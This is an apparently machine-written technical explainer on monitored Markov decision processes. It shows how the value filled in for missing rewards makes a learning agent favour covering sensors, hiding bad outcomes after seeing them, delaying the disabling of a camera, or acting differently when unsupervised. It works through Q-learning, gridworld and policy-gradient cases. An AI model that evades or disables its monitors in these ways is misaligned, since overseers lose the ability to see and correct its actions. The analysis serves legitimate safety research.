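# How the Default Value for Missing Rewards Shapes a Learning Agent's Incentive Toward Its Monitor

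## Rewards that exist but are not reported

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. In textbook problems, the agent receives a reward after every action. In practice, some process has to deliver the reward, such as a sensor, an automatic grader or a person watching. This process is called the monitor, and it can fail. When a sensor breaks or the person goes home, the training procedure has a record of the action but no reward for it.

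When a reward is not reported, the learning algorithm can substitute a constant such as zero, discard the sample, assign a penalty, use an estimate from a learned reward model, or assume the lowest reward consistent with the evidence. This choice determines whether the agent scores better with its monitor working or with it gone.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a household robot. The owner and a few sensors give the robot positive rewards for clean dishes and negative ones for spilled water. But the owner is sometimes out, and the sensors do not cover every room. If the robot spills water and neither the owner nor a sensor detects it, the robot receives no negative reward, even though the spill is just as bad as one the owner sees.

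A state is the situation at a given moment, such as where the robot stands and which dishes are dirty. An action takes the robot to a new state and earns a reward. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. (With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds about 0.35.) A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

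### The monitored Markov decision process

An ordinary MDP doesn't represent the owner's absence. Parisi and colleagues represent it by pairing the environment with a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards. For the robot, the monitor's state might record whether the owner is home and how much battery a sensor has left. A monitor action might be asking for feedback or doing nothing. At every step the robot takes an environment action and a monitor action together. The monitor's next state depends on both, so an ordinary action, such as walking out of a sensor's range, can affect whether the robot observes a reward.

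There are also two rewards. The environment reward, rᵉ, depends only on the environment's state and the robot's action there. The monitor reward, rᵐ, depends on the monitor's state and the monitor action. It is usually negative, for example to account for the owner's time, though the framework doesn't require this. The agent sees rᵉ only through the monitor function, which takes rᵉ and the monitor's state and action and returns either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning that no reward was reported.

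The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including every environment reward that came back as ⊥. The monitor changes what the agent sees but not the environment reward its action earns. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) makes the same point with the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task stays the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

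*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes an agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. A button switches monitoring on and off. While monitoring is on, the agent sees the reward for any coin it collects and incurs a penalty of 1 per step. While it is off, the agent sees ⊥ instead of the reward and incurs no penalty. If the discount factor is high enough, the optimal policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, so the agent collects a reward that never appears in its data. An agent that has never pushed the button cannot learn that this policy is optimal.

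Parisi and colleagues model the monitor as a separate process rather than treating a missing reward as a late one, because the reward may never come. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the floor may dry before the owner returns, or the robot may spill only where the owner never looks. Even if the owner sees the wet floor and gives a negative reward, the agent has to trace it back through a long series of actions to the right one. The monitor's state also needs to stay separate from the environment's state so that a robot can apply what it learned from a spill in front of the owner to a spill in an empty house.

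Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) note in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* that the ordinary MDP is the special case of a Mon-MDP in which every reward is visible, the monitor reward is zero, and the monitor has one state and one action. Active reinforcement learning is another special case. The agent sees a reward only if it accepts a penalty, and the rewards it doesn't see still count towards its total. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study this setting in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, as do Schulze and Evans (2018) in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*.

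### What an unobserved reward is not

⊥ means that a step's reward was not reported, so the step could have earned 1, 0 or −10. It is easily misread as zero. In a sparse-reward task, such as a maze with a reward only at the exit, the agent receives zero at almost every step, and each zero correctly reports that the step earned nothing. Frequent rewards elsewhere do not reveal the missing ones. In a variant of the corridor, Parisi and colleagues replace the zeros on the empty cells with negative rewards that shrink as the agent nears the large coin, so nearly every step gives useful information. The agent still has to push the button to find out what either coin is worth.

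Receiving ⊥ also differs from having a partly hidden state. A robot with a fogged camera may not know which room it is in, a problem studied in the large literature on partially observable MDPs. A robot that receives ⊥ can know that it is in the kitchen and has just tipped over a jug, but it doesn't see the reward for doing so. A real robot can have both problems at once.

A falsified reward is a harder problem than an unreported one, because the agent receives a wrong number and nothing marks it as wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper proves that if any pattern of corruption is possible, no learning method can do well, because the robot cannot tell whether the shower reading or the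 housework readings are false. A policy's regret is the true reward it forgoes compared with the best policy for the situation it is actually in. Under these conditions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

An unobserved reward is easier to handle than a false one because the monitor marks it as missing by returning ⊥. This advantage lasts only as long as the training procedure keeps the mark. If the procedure replaces ⊥ with 0, the update treats that 0 like any other reward. If the action's true reward was −10, the agent is then learning from a false reward that the training procedure introduced.

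### Truthful monitors and solvable problems

Most results about monitored MDPs assume a truthful monitor, which returns either the exact environment reward or ⊥. Kazemipour and colleagues explain that this assumption rules out pathological cases, such as a monitor that always returns zero. It also rules out human graders, who make mistakes, and the common practice of clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which turns a reward of −10 into −1.

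The other standard assumption is that the monitor is ergodic, meaning that an agent that explores forever will eventually observe the reward for every environment state and action. The agent need not be able to observe it in every monitor state. For example, the owner can be away for some spills, as long as the owner is sometimes home for each kind of spill. Parisi and colleagues prove that one algorithm, which learns a model of the reward, converges to an optimal policy if the problem has finitely many states and actions, the monitor is truthful and ergodic, and the agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other.

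Without ergodicity, an optimal policy still exists, but the agent may be unable to identify it. To define when it can, Parisi and colleagues call two monitored MDPs indistinguishable if, under every policy, each possible record of the agent's observations has the same probability in both. The two may still differ in environment rewards that the monitor never shows. A monitored MDP is solvable if at least one policy is optimal for every monitored MDP indistinguishable from it, and unsolvable otherwise.

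Their example of an unsolvable problem is a small grid with a visible reward of 1 at the goal and one cell that always returns ⊥. Under the best policy, the agent walks through that cell if its hidden reward is 1 and around it if the reward is −1, but the agent cannot learn from experience which reward it is. It can still learn that reaching the goal is better than wandering over cells worth 0. They call a problem hopeless only when the agent can learn nothing about the environment reward, as with a monitor that returns ⊥ everywhere.

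Kazemipour and colleagues treat a single never-observable reward as enough to make a problem unsolvable, which is slightly too strong on the definition above. If the robot must begin every day by leaving its charging dock, the reward for doing so adds the same amount to every policy's total, so hiding it doesn't change which policy is best. But they seem right that it is unrealistic to assume every reward is eventually observable, since sensors have limited coverage and a human supervisor may never be available in the evening. When some rewards are never observable, they aim for a "minimax-optimal" policy, the best one under worst-case assumptions about those rewards.

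If the monitor is truthful and ergodic, the agent can eventually learn the value of a missing reward from rewards it observes at other times. But if a reward is never reported, any value filled in for it is an assumption that the agent can't check by observing that reward.

### The default value and the monitor incentive

The default value, d, is the number that training uses in place of an unobserved reward. To see what a given d does, hold the agent's environment action fixed and compare the credit it receives with the monitor on and with the monitor off. With the monitor on, training credits the action with rᵉ plus the monitor reward for being on. With the monitor off, it credits d plus the monitor reward for being off. The difference is the monitor incentive for that step:

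monitor incentive = (rᵉ − d) + (rᵐ with monitor on − rᵐ with monitor off)

For a longer stretch of behaviour, the monitor incentive is the total return that training credits with the monitor on, minus the total return it credits with the monitor off. Training favours keeping the monitor if the result is positive and losing it if the result is negative. If the result is zero, the agent is monitor-indifferent.

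Only one of the two brackets, the difference in monitor rewards, is part of the task. If monitoring reduces the reward by 0.2 per step, an agent that already knows the rewards does better without it. The other bracket, rᵉ − d, comes from the default alone. The action earns rᵉ whether or not the monitor reports it, so this term would be zero if rewards were counted correctly.

Parisi and colleagues give a three-state example in which monitoring is free and the agent can ask for it or decline it at each move. Going from A to B earns 2, and going back earns −10. Between B and C, the agent gains 1 in one direction and loses 1 in the other. The optimal policy is to move back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0 per round trip. If the default for missing rewards, d, is 0, the monitor incentive (the reward minus d) is 2 from A to B and −10 from B to A. Training therefore favours asking for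 monitoring from A to B and declining it from B to A. The agent is then credited with 2 for a round trip between A and B, although the true total is −8.

The monitor incentive can affect an agent's behaviour even when the agent doesn't control its monitor. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, includes one with an "absent supervisor". A shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that brings a punishment only when the supervisor is present. The desired behaviour is to take the long path in both cases. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives figures for a version in which the supervisor is present in half the episodes and the punishment is 30. The long path earns 41 with or without the supervisor, so its monitor incentive is 0. Without the supervisor, the shortcut has a reported reward of 47 but should earn 17 after the punishment,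 so its monitor incentive is 17 − 47 = −30.

The agent in this grid cannot send the supervisor away, but it behaves differently when the supervisor is absent, because the better option returns 41 rather than 17 under supervision and 47 rather than 41 without it. No ⊥ appears here. The punishment is left out of the total, which has the same effect as giving the missing part a default of zero. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits these environments for language models, sets the same standard of safety, that the agent should behave consistently whether or not supervision is present.

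Here, "incentive" means what training reinforces if the agent tries an action. Suppose the household robot, while exploring at random, drapes a towel over a sensor, and training credits the next hour with a higher return than it would have with the sensor uncovered. Training then makes the robot more likely to do this again. If the robot never does it, training has nothing to reinforce. An incentive in this sense doesn't imply that the trained robot wants to be rid of its monitor, or that it represents the sensor as a monitor at all.

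The monitor incentive also leaves out the value of information, because the credited return includes the penalty for observing a reward but not the benefit of what the agent learns from it. Krueger and colleagues point out that observing a reward is always worse, by at least the penalty, than taking the same action without observing, and that an agent that never observes rewards learns nothing about the problem. So an agent can have a negative monitor incentive and still need its monitor to learn the task.

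When monitoring is free, the formula implies that the agent is indifferent to it at every step only if d equals the average environment reward for the action taken. A single constant can meet that condition for all actions only if they all have the same average reward, in which case the agent would have nothing to learn from the environment reward.

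## Zero and other constants

The simplest default is a fixed number, usually zero. Zero can become the default by accident, for example when a program sets the reward to zero at the start of each step and overwrites it only if a report arrives. Parisi and colleagues compare using zero to treating the problem as a sparse-reward task. A constant default gives the agent the wrong credit for some actions. If the agent can influence its monitor, the constant also lets it avoid bad rewards, and the resulting gain is easy to calculate.

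### A floor under bad outcomes

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. This Q-value estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

When the monitor returns ⊥, the reward is missing from the target, and training puts d in its place.

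Suppose the agent can switch its monitor on or off at every step. Monitoring costs c per step, and the switch does nothing except show or hide the reward. Let r be the average environment reward for some action, and let V be the average value of the state that comes next, meaning the highest Q-value there. The same environment action then has two targets:

monitor on: r − c + γV

monitor off: d + γV

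The γV term is the same in both, because the switch doesn't change where the agent goes next or what it can do there. The learned policy picks the larger target, so the action is worth

max(r − c, d) + γV

This is an ordinary Q-learning target with max(r − c, d) as the reward. The agent therefore learns to maximise the sum of max(r − c, d), although its task is to maximise the sum of r. (An agent that already knows the rewards does best with the monitor off, which earns it r.) With c = 0.2 and d = 0, the numbers look like this:

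| Environment reward, r | Credit with monitor on | Credit with monitor off | Larger credit | Error compared with r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 (on) | 0.2 too low |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 (off) | 0.1 too low |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 (off) | none |
| −1 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 (off) | 1 too high |
| −10 | −10.2 | 0 | 0 (off) | 10 too high |

An agent that switches its monitor off never receives less than the default d. When the true reward r is below d, the credit is too high by d − r, an error that grows as the outcome gets worse. For good outcomes, the credit falls short of the true reward by at most c.

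Outcomes below the floor also become indistinguishable. With d = 0, a robot that hides its accidents gets 0 whether it chips a plate or floods the kitchen. Parisi and colleagues warn that an agent should not take a missing reward to mean that all behaviour is equally desirable, but a constant default trains it to treat all outcomes below the floor that way.

The floor does limited harm in a single decision. The credit max(r − c, d) never falls as r rises, so no action gets more credit than the best one, though others may tie with it. A robot that can either wash a plate for 1 or smash it for −10 still gets more credit for washing it. The floor does more harm when rewards add up over several steps, because a sequence with a small gain and a large hidden loss can get more credit than one that loses nothing.

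### The three-state example

The earlier example with states A, B and C shows this at its smallest. Monitoring is free there, so with a default of d, and ignoring discounting, training credits the two loops with

A–B: max(2, d) + max(−10, d)

B–C: max(1, d) + max(−1, d)

With d = 0, the floor removes a loss of 10 from the A–B loop and a loss of only 1 from the B–C loop, so the worse loop comes out ahead. Other defaults give different results:

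| Default, d | Credit for A–B | Credit for B–C | Loop with more credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | 0 | B–C |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | B–C |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | A–B |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | A–B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A–B |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | tie |

The agent learns the right loop for any default below −2. It doesn't have to be as low as the worst reward, only low enough to outweigh the gain of 2 that makes the A–B loop attractive. At d = −3, an agent that moved from B to A would still get more credit if unmonitored, but the loop as a whole would no longer be worth taking. To find this threshold, though, a designer has to know the rewards of both loops, including the −10 that the agent is hiding.

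Parisi and colleagues also consider a monitor that clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so it reports 1 and −1 for both loops. An agent that asks for monitoring at every step concludes that the loops are equally good. Changing the default d can't fix this, because a default only replaces missing rewards, and here the monitor reports the −10 as −1.

### Choosing before the outcome, hiding after it

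In the calculation so far, the agent sets the monitor before it knows how its action will turn out. If the outcome is random, the credit is max(E[r] − c, d), where E[r] is the average reward. If the agent can instead see the outcome before deciding whether to let the monitor report it, the credit is E[max(r − c, d)], because the agent takes the better option separately for each outcome.

Suppose the robot can carry a stack of plates across the kitchen quickly or carefully. If it carries them quickly, it drops them one time in ten. It earns −10 when it drops them and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of −0.1. Carrying them carefully always earns 0.5. Monitoring carries no penalty, and the default for missing rewards is 0.

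If the robot has to decide whether to cover the sensor before it sets off, the quick way is worth max(−0.1, 0) = 0 and the careful way is worth 0.5, so it learns to be careful. If it can cover the sensor after dropping the plates, the quick way is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so it learns to hurry. A constant default can therefore reverse even a one-step decision if the agent can hide outcomes after seeing them.

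E[max(r − c, d)] is at least as large as max(E[r] − c, d), and the gap tends to grow as the rewards become more spread out. An agent that can hide outcomes afterwards keeps the full benefit of the good ones and never gets less than d from the bad ones. The buyer of a stock option has the same payoff, and an option's value rises with the stock's volatility. Training with such a default pushes the agent towards risky actions, even if they are worse on average.

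In a monitored MDP, the agent picks its environment action and its monitor action together, so hiding an outcome after the fact takes two steps. In the first, the plates fall and the new state includes broken plates on the floor. In the second, the agent can still act before the monitor registers them. The time it has depends on the delay between an event and its report. The robot has no time if a sensor registers the crash immediately, but it has hours if the owner inspects the kitchen once a day.

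The robot can gain from hiding even if hiding sometimes fails. If a towel over the sensor blocks the report with probability q, the robot gains q(d − r) on average by using it. With d = 0, r = −10 and q = 0.3, the gain is 3. A less reliable method makes the incentive smaller, but doesn't remove it unless using the towel itself reduces the robot's reward by at least q(d − r).

### Switching the monitor off for good

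Some monitors don't come back on. The robot might break a camera that nobody repairs. Training then credits d at every later step, which adds up to

d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ)

Let V_on be the return the agent expects if it carries on with the monitor working, including the cost of monitoring. The agent gains by disabling the monitor if

d/(1 − γ) > V_on

If the agent earns r̄ per step on average under monitoring, V_on is (r̄ − c)/(1 − γ), and the condition becomes d > r̄ − c. An agent that can only disable the monitor permanently therefore compares the default with its average reward, whereas one that can switch the monitor at every step compares it with the reward for a single action.

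That average depends on the agent's skill. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward per step gives a total return of 100 times that reward. If the default is 0, disabling the monitor gives a return of 0. A robot early in training might break things often enough to average −0.3 per step, for an expected return of −30 under monitoring, so it would gain 30 by disabling the monitor. After more practice it might average 0.2, for a return of 20, and would lose 20 by disabling the monitor. A weaker agent therefore has more to gain from disabling its monitor. So does an agent with a harder task, because even the best achievable average reward may be below d.

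If the camera is restored at the start of each training episode, the robot can keep learning and may stop breaking it. If the damage lasts, the robot gets no further rewards to learn from, so its estimate of what it could achieve under monitoring stays at the beginner's level and it still has a reason to keep the camera off.

Disabling a monitor may take some effort, such as a detour to reach the camera. If this effort reduces the agent's reward once by k, the agent still gains if (d − r̄ + c)/(1 − γ) is larger than k. With γ = 0.99, a difference of only 0.05 per step makes up for a one-off loss of up to 5. As γ approaches 1, any difference in favour of the default eventually outweighs any fixed loss.

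An agent can also gain from waiting before it disables the monitor. Suppose the default is 0 and the robot's day starts with ten easy tasks worth 5 each, followed by many hard tasks on which it averages −1. Disabling the camera at the start of the day would forfeit the credit for the easy tasks. The robot maximises its credited return by completing those ten tasks under monitoring and then breaking the camera, and its behaviour during the ten tasks gives no sign that it will do so.

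Once the monitor is permanently off, training gives every action the same reward d, even though the environment reward still depends on the action. All Q-values then converge to d/(1 − γ), and the agent's behaviour depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. The exception is an action that ends the episode, because the agent receives no further rewards after it. Training therefore favours delaying the end if d is positive and reaching it quickly if d is negative.

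Some algorithms set a different quantity to zero, with similar results. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), which studies how to choose the rewards to label when feedback is limited, uses a version of Q-learning that treats a missing reward as undefined, in effect setting the unknown Q-values to zero. The paper contrasts this with the UDS algorithm, which sets the unknown rewards to zero.

The difference matters because a Q-value includes all later rewards. Suppose the robot has to cross an unmonitored room to reach a monitored one, where it will earn 5. With a zero reward, crossing the first room is worth 0 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. With a zero Q-value, it is worth 0. If the second room brings −5 instead, the values are −4.95 and 0. Under the zero-Q rule, a single unmonitored step gets the same value as permanently disabling the monitor with d = 0, even if the monitor returns one step later. The agent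 learns to avoid unmonitored rooms on the way to positive rewards and to prefer them on the way to negative ones.

*Which Rewards Matter?* justifies leaving missing rewards undefined by arguing that estimates of them may be arbitrarily wrong. That is a fair objection to guessing, but a Q-value of zero is also a guess, and it covers all future rewards rather than the reward for one step.

### Why zero is not neutral

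Whether zero is a good or bad reward depends on the scale the designer happened to use, so filling in zero for a missing reward is an assumption about what that reward was, even though it looks neutral.

The household robot could be scored in two ways. The first gives it −1 for every hour the kitchen is dirty and 0 for every hour it is clean. The second adds 1 to every reward, giving 0 for a dirty hour and 1 for a clean one. If the robot's job never ends, this adds 1/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so both scorings have the same best policy and describe the same task.

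With d = 0 and free monitoring, they create opposite incentives:

| | Dirty hour | Clean hour | Effect of d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of −1 and 0 | −1 − 0 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | favours losing the monitor |
| Rewards of 0 and 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | favours keeping the monitor |

The same holds if the robot can disable the camera permanently. Under the first scoring, any policy that ever leaves the kitchen dirty has a negative return, so the robot gains by breaking the camera unless it always keeps the kitchen clean. No policy has a negative return under the second scoring, so the robot never gains by breaking the camera. A programmer who shifts the reward scale for convenience without changing the default can therefore create or remove this incentive.

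The first bracket of the monitor incentive depends only on the difference r − d. Adding b to every reward has the same effect on it as lowering d by b. So "use zero" doesn't specify a default until the designer also says where zero lies on the reward scale.

The two scorings are equivalent only if the robot can't affect how long the task lasts. If the task ends when the last dish is clean, a reward of −1 per step gives the robot a reason to hurry. Adding 1 to each step removes that reason, and adding 2 rewards the robot for being slow. The offset is then part of the task, so the designer can't change it just to improve the monitor incentive.

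A designer might try to remove the dependence on the scale by subtracting the average reward from every reward before the update. If training fills in zero for missing rewards after this step, the default equals the average reward, and both kitchen scorings produce the same incentives. If it fills in the zero before this step, the problem remains. Even with the zero filled in afterward, the agent still does better unmonitored when its action would earn a below-average reward, and the average may drift if it covers only recently reported rewards.

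Suppose four equally common actions are worth −10, 0, 1 and 2. Their average is −1.75, so the agent gains by hiding the −10. The average of the visible rewards is then 1, so the agent also gains by hiding the 0. That raises the average to 1.5, so the agent gains by hiding the 1 too. Only the action worth 2 is still visible, and training credits every hidden action with about 2.

No choice of constant avoids the problem, and the proof takes only a few lines. The monitor incentive for an action with average reward r is r − c − d. For two actions with average rewards r₁ and r₂, the incentives differ by

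(r₁ − c − d) − (r₂ − c − d) = r₁ − r₂

The default d cancels out of the difference between any two incentives, so changing it moves all the incentives up or down by the same amount. They can all be zero only if every action has the same average reward, c + d.

A designer who uses a constant d can therefore only choose where it falls relative to the range of r − c. If d lies below the range, training favours monitoring for every action. If d lies above it, training favours losing the monitor for every action. If d lies inside it, training favours monitoring for the better actions and hiding the worse ones.

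### Constant defaults in small grids

Parisi and colleagues tested all these kinds of constants on 3×3 grids. The agent starts in the top-left cell and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 50 steps. Ordinary moves earn 0.

In the Simple grid, the agent can ask for monitoring with each move, and each request lowers its total reward by 0.2. If it doesn't ask, it sees ⊥. The Penalty grid adds cells that earn −10 on a quicker route to the goal. The Button grid has the same penalty cells, but instead of asking for monitoring, the agent switches the monitor on or off by moving down against a button in the bottom-right cell. The monitor starts each episode on or off at random, and each step with it on lowers the total reward by 0.2. In all three grids, the optimal policy is to reach the goal without monitoring, avoiding any penalty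 cells. In the Button grid, this means switching the monitor off on the way if it starts on.

Each agent trained for 10,000 steps with γ = 0.99, using 100 random seeds. A comparison agent faced the same monitoring costs but saw every reward. It learned an optimal policy in all 100 runs on each grid, after an average of 97 steps on the Simple grid, 353 on the Penalty grid and 612 on the Button grid. The grids are easy, so any failure under a constant default comes from how the agent handles missing rewards.

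For the two grids in which the agent asks for monitoring step by step, max(r − 0.2, d) gives the following credits:

| Default, d | Ordinary move (r = 0) | Penalty cell (r = −10) | Goal (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.2 (on) | −10 (off) | 0.8 (on) |
| 0 | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 0.8 (on) |
| 1 | 1 (off) | 1 (off) | 1 (off) |

With a default of 0, the agent in the Simple grid learns to ask for monitoring as it moves into the goal. This matches the table, where moving into the goal is the only move that gets more credit with the monitor on. The mistake is small, since the agent loses 0.2 to see a reward it would have earned anyway.

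In the Penalty grid, the same default leads the agent straight over the penalty cells without asking for monitoring. As the table shows, an unmonitored penalty cell gets the same credit as an ordinary one, so the agent compares routes only by length. If the safe route takes two extra steps, discounting lowers the credit for the goal from 0.8 to about 0.784. The agent avoids losing that 0.016 of credit but takes a true loss of 10 for each penalty cell it crosses.

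In the Button grid, the comparison has to cover a whole stretch of behaviour, because the monitor stays on or off until the next press. With a default of 0 and the monitor off, the agent receives 0 whatever it does, even when it reaches the goal. With the monitor on, it gets 1 for the goal minus 0.2 for each step on the way. Ignoring discounting, switching the monitor on is worthwhile if it then stays on for fewer than five steps. Parisi and colleagues found that the agent learns to press the button and then go to the goal, without avoiding penalty cells on the way to the button. The optimal policy, by contrast, uses the button only to turn the monitor off.

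With a default of −10, the agent always seeks monitoring. The table has one exception, the penalty cells, where the agent gets −10 if unmonitored and −10.2 if monitored. Only a default below −10.2, the lowest reward minus the cost of monitoring, would favour monitoring there too. The exception doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because its policy avoids the penalty cells. This agent is safer than the one trained with 0, but it is still not optimal, because it keeps incurring the cost of monitoring after it has learned the rewards.

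A default of 1 gives the worst results of the three. The agent never asks for monitoring or goes to the goal. Each unmonitored step gets a credit of 1, the same as the goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode. If the agent keeps wandering, its credited return approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, or about 40 if only the 50 steps of one episode count. Its true return is at most 0, and each penalty cell it enters subtracts 10.

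In the Button grid with a default of 1, an agent that starts with the monitor on walks to the button, avoiding the penalty cells because penalties still count, and switches the monitor off. After that, every step is worth 1 wherever the agent goes, so it wanders around without avoiding those cells. The permanent-disabling condition applies here even though the agent could switch the monitor back on. An automatic grader that counts a missing failure report as a pass works like a default of this kind, since an agent that stops the report from arriving gets full credit for anything it does.

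A much smaller positive default is enough to keep the agent away from the goal. In the Simple grid, an agent one move from the goal gets a credit of 0.8 if it goes there at once with the monitor on. If it first waits for one unmonitored step, it gets d + 0.99 × 0.8 = d + 0.792. Waiting is better if d is above 0.008, and the same comparison applies at the next step, so the agent never goes.

Parisi and colleagues consider giving the agent an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states, whenever the environment reward is unobservable. They object that a bonus can't replace the reward the agent is supposed to maximise. A bonus used this way is also a positive default. By the calculation above, a bonus of 0.01 per step would be enough to make unmonitored wandering better than finishing the task, at least until the states become familiar and the bonus shrinks. A bonus that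 the agent gets on every step, monitored or not, doesn't have this effect on the choice to be monitored, because it adds the same amount to both options.

Parisi and colleagues also ran the zero default on three harder grids, and it never reached an optimal policy on any of them. In one, the monitor is on at the start of each episode, stays on from one step to the next with a probability of 80%, and never comes back on once it is off. The agent cannot control the monitor and receives no penalty for being monitored, so it has no opportunity to hide anything. The default still harms learning because it credits every action with 0 once the monitor goes off, which gives the agent no reason to finish walking to the goal.

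All of these results come from agents that store a separate Q-value for each combination of states and actions. Mohammedalamen and Bowling note that earlier work on monitored MDPs was limited to simple, tabular cases. With a table, the agent can learn that a penalty cell is worth −10 when monitored and 0 when not, without either value affecting the other. A neural network shares what it learns between similar situations, so learning one value might shift its estimate of the other. The grids therefore don't show how quickly a larger system would learn to exploit a constant default. The incentive doesn't depend on the table, since max(r − c, d) follows from the rewards that training assigns.

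Three constants are a small sample, but for the Simple grid we can use the formula to check all the others. The optimal policy reaches the goal without asking for monitoring. Since the monitored goal gets a credit of 0.8, the agent will skip monitoring on that move only if d is at least 0.8. But if d is above 0.008, the agent gets more credit for staying away from the goal. No constant meets both conditions, so none can produce the optimal policy, even in a nine-cell grid where the only rewards are 0 and 1.

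## Dropping the sample

Since every constant is a guess, a designer may prefer to discard the steps where the monitor returns ⊥ and train only on rewards the agent has seen. The agent still needs a value for acting unmonitored so that it can choose between that and acting monitored. If training never supplies one, the agent uses whatever value it already had. Parisi and colleagues note that discarding these steps could be mistaken for a safe strategy, because the agent disregards samples with incomplete information.

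### The initial value in Q-learning

Every entry in a Q-table starts at some number, Q₀. The choice of Q₀ usually matters little, because updates soon overwrite it. But if training skips every step with an unobserved reward, the entries for unmonitored actions stay at Q₀ permanently.

This amounts to a default for the reward. An update changes nothing if Q(s, a) already equals its target, reward + γV. Skipping an update therefore has the same effect as running it with

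d = Q(s, a) − γV

So d now varies with the agent's current estimate, and equals whatever reward would leave that estimate unchanged. For an action the agent only ever takes unmonitored, that estimate is Q₀.

Parisi and colleagues ran this algorithm, which they call "ignore", on their 3×3 grids with Q₀ = −10. In the Simple and Penalty grids, the agent learned to ask for monitoring at every step, losing 0.2 each time. In the Button grid, it walked to the goal if the monitor was on but moved at random if the monitor was off, because training had never updated its values for those states.

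They then varied the initial value. With Q₀ = 0, the agent still reached the goal and still always asked for monitoring. With Q₀ = 1, it never asked and always acted randomly. A short calculation for the Simple grid shows why. If the agent asks for monitoring on every move, the last move is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and each earlier move subtracts another 0.2 and adds a little discounting:

| Moves to the goal | Value if monitored all the way |
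|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 5 | −0.02 |

The agent asks for monitoring wherever this value is above Q₀. No cell in a 3×3 grid is more than four moves from any other, so with Q₀ = 0 the agent asks in every cell. With Q₀ = 0.5, it would ask only within two moves of the goal and move at random farther away, and with Q₀ = 1 it would never ask. On a larger grid, even Q₀ = 0 would fail, because the value of asking would be below 0 five moves from the goal.

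Programmers often choose high initial values because they make an agent try every action at least once before settling on one. Parisi and colleagues found that this only slowed learning for an agent that sees all its rewards. But if the agent drops samples with missing rewards, high initial values make it avoid its monitor permanently. In a neural network, updates for monitored actions also shift the estimates for unmonitored ones, so the default is whatever value the network extrapolates rather than the initial value.

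Skipping the whole update also discards information the agent did receive, such as the monitor reward. Parisi and colleagues therefore tried keeping two tables, one for environment rewards that changes only when the agent observes one, and another for monitor rewards that changes at every step. The environment-reward table doesn't distinguish monitored moves from unmonitored ones, so what the agent learns about a penalty cell while monitored also applies while unmonitored, and Q₀ no longer remains as a separate value for acting unobserved.

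Two versions of this method found the optimal policy in all 100 runs on the Simple and Penalty grids, but neither found it in any run on the Button grid. One version picks the action with the highest sum across both tables. In the top-left cell, with the monitor on, the safe route has the highest value in the environment table and the quickest way to end the episode has the highest in the monitor table, but walking into a wall has the highest sum. The other version picks its move from the environment table first, so it never makes the detour to switch the monitor off. On the harder grid where the monitor shuts off at random, the two versions succeeded in 73 and 72 runs out of 100, compared with 97 for an agent that filled in missing rewards from a reward model.

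### The baseline in policy-gradient training

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The model gives an answer y to a prompt, with probability π(y), and receives a reward r. Training then moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to

(r − b) ∇log π(y)

Here ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes the answer y more likely, and b is the baseline that the reward is compared with. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below.

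Let o be 1 if the reward arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If training drops the samples with missing rewards, the expected update is

E[o(r − b) ∇log π(y)]

This is exactly the gradient of

E[o·r + (1 − o)·b]

with b held fixed. In this second expression, every missing reward counts as b.

The proof uses two standard facts. The first is that the gradient of an expected reward equals the expectation of that reward times ∇log π(y). Applied to the second expression, this gives

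E[(o·r + (1 − o)·b) ∇log π(y)]

The other is that E[∇log π(y)] = 0. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise them all. We can therefore subtract b inside the bracket without changing the result. The bracket becomes o·r + (1 − o)·b − b = o(r − b), which gives the dropping update again.

The result is exact. Whether a report arrives can be random and can depend on the answer, as long as the parameters affect its arrival only through the answer. The baseline must not depend on the answer being scored.

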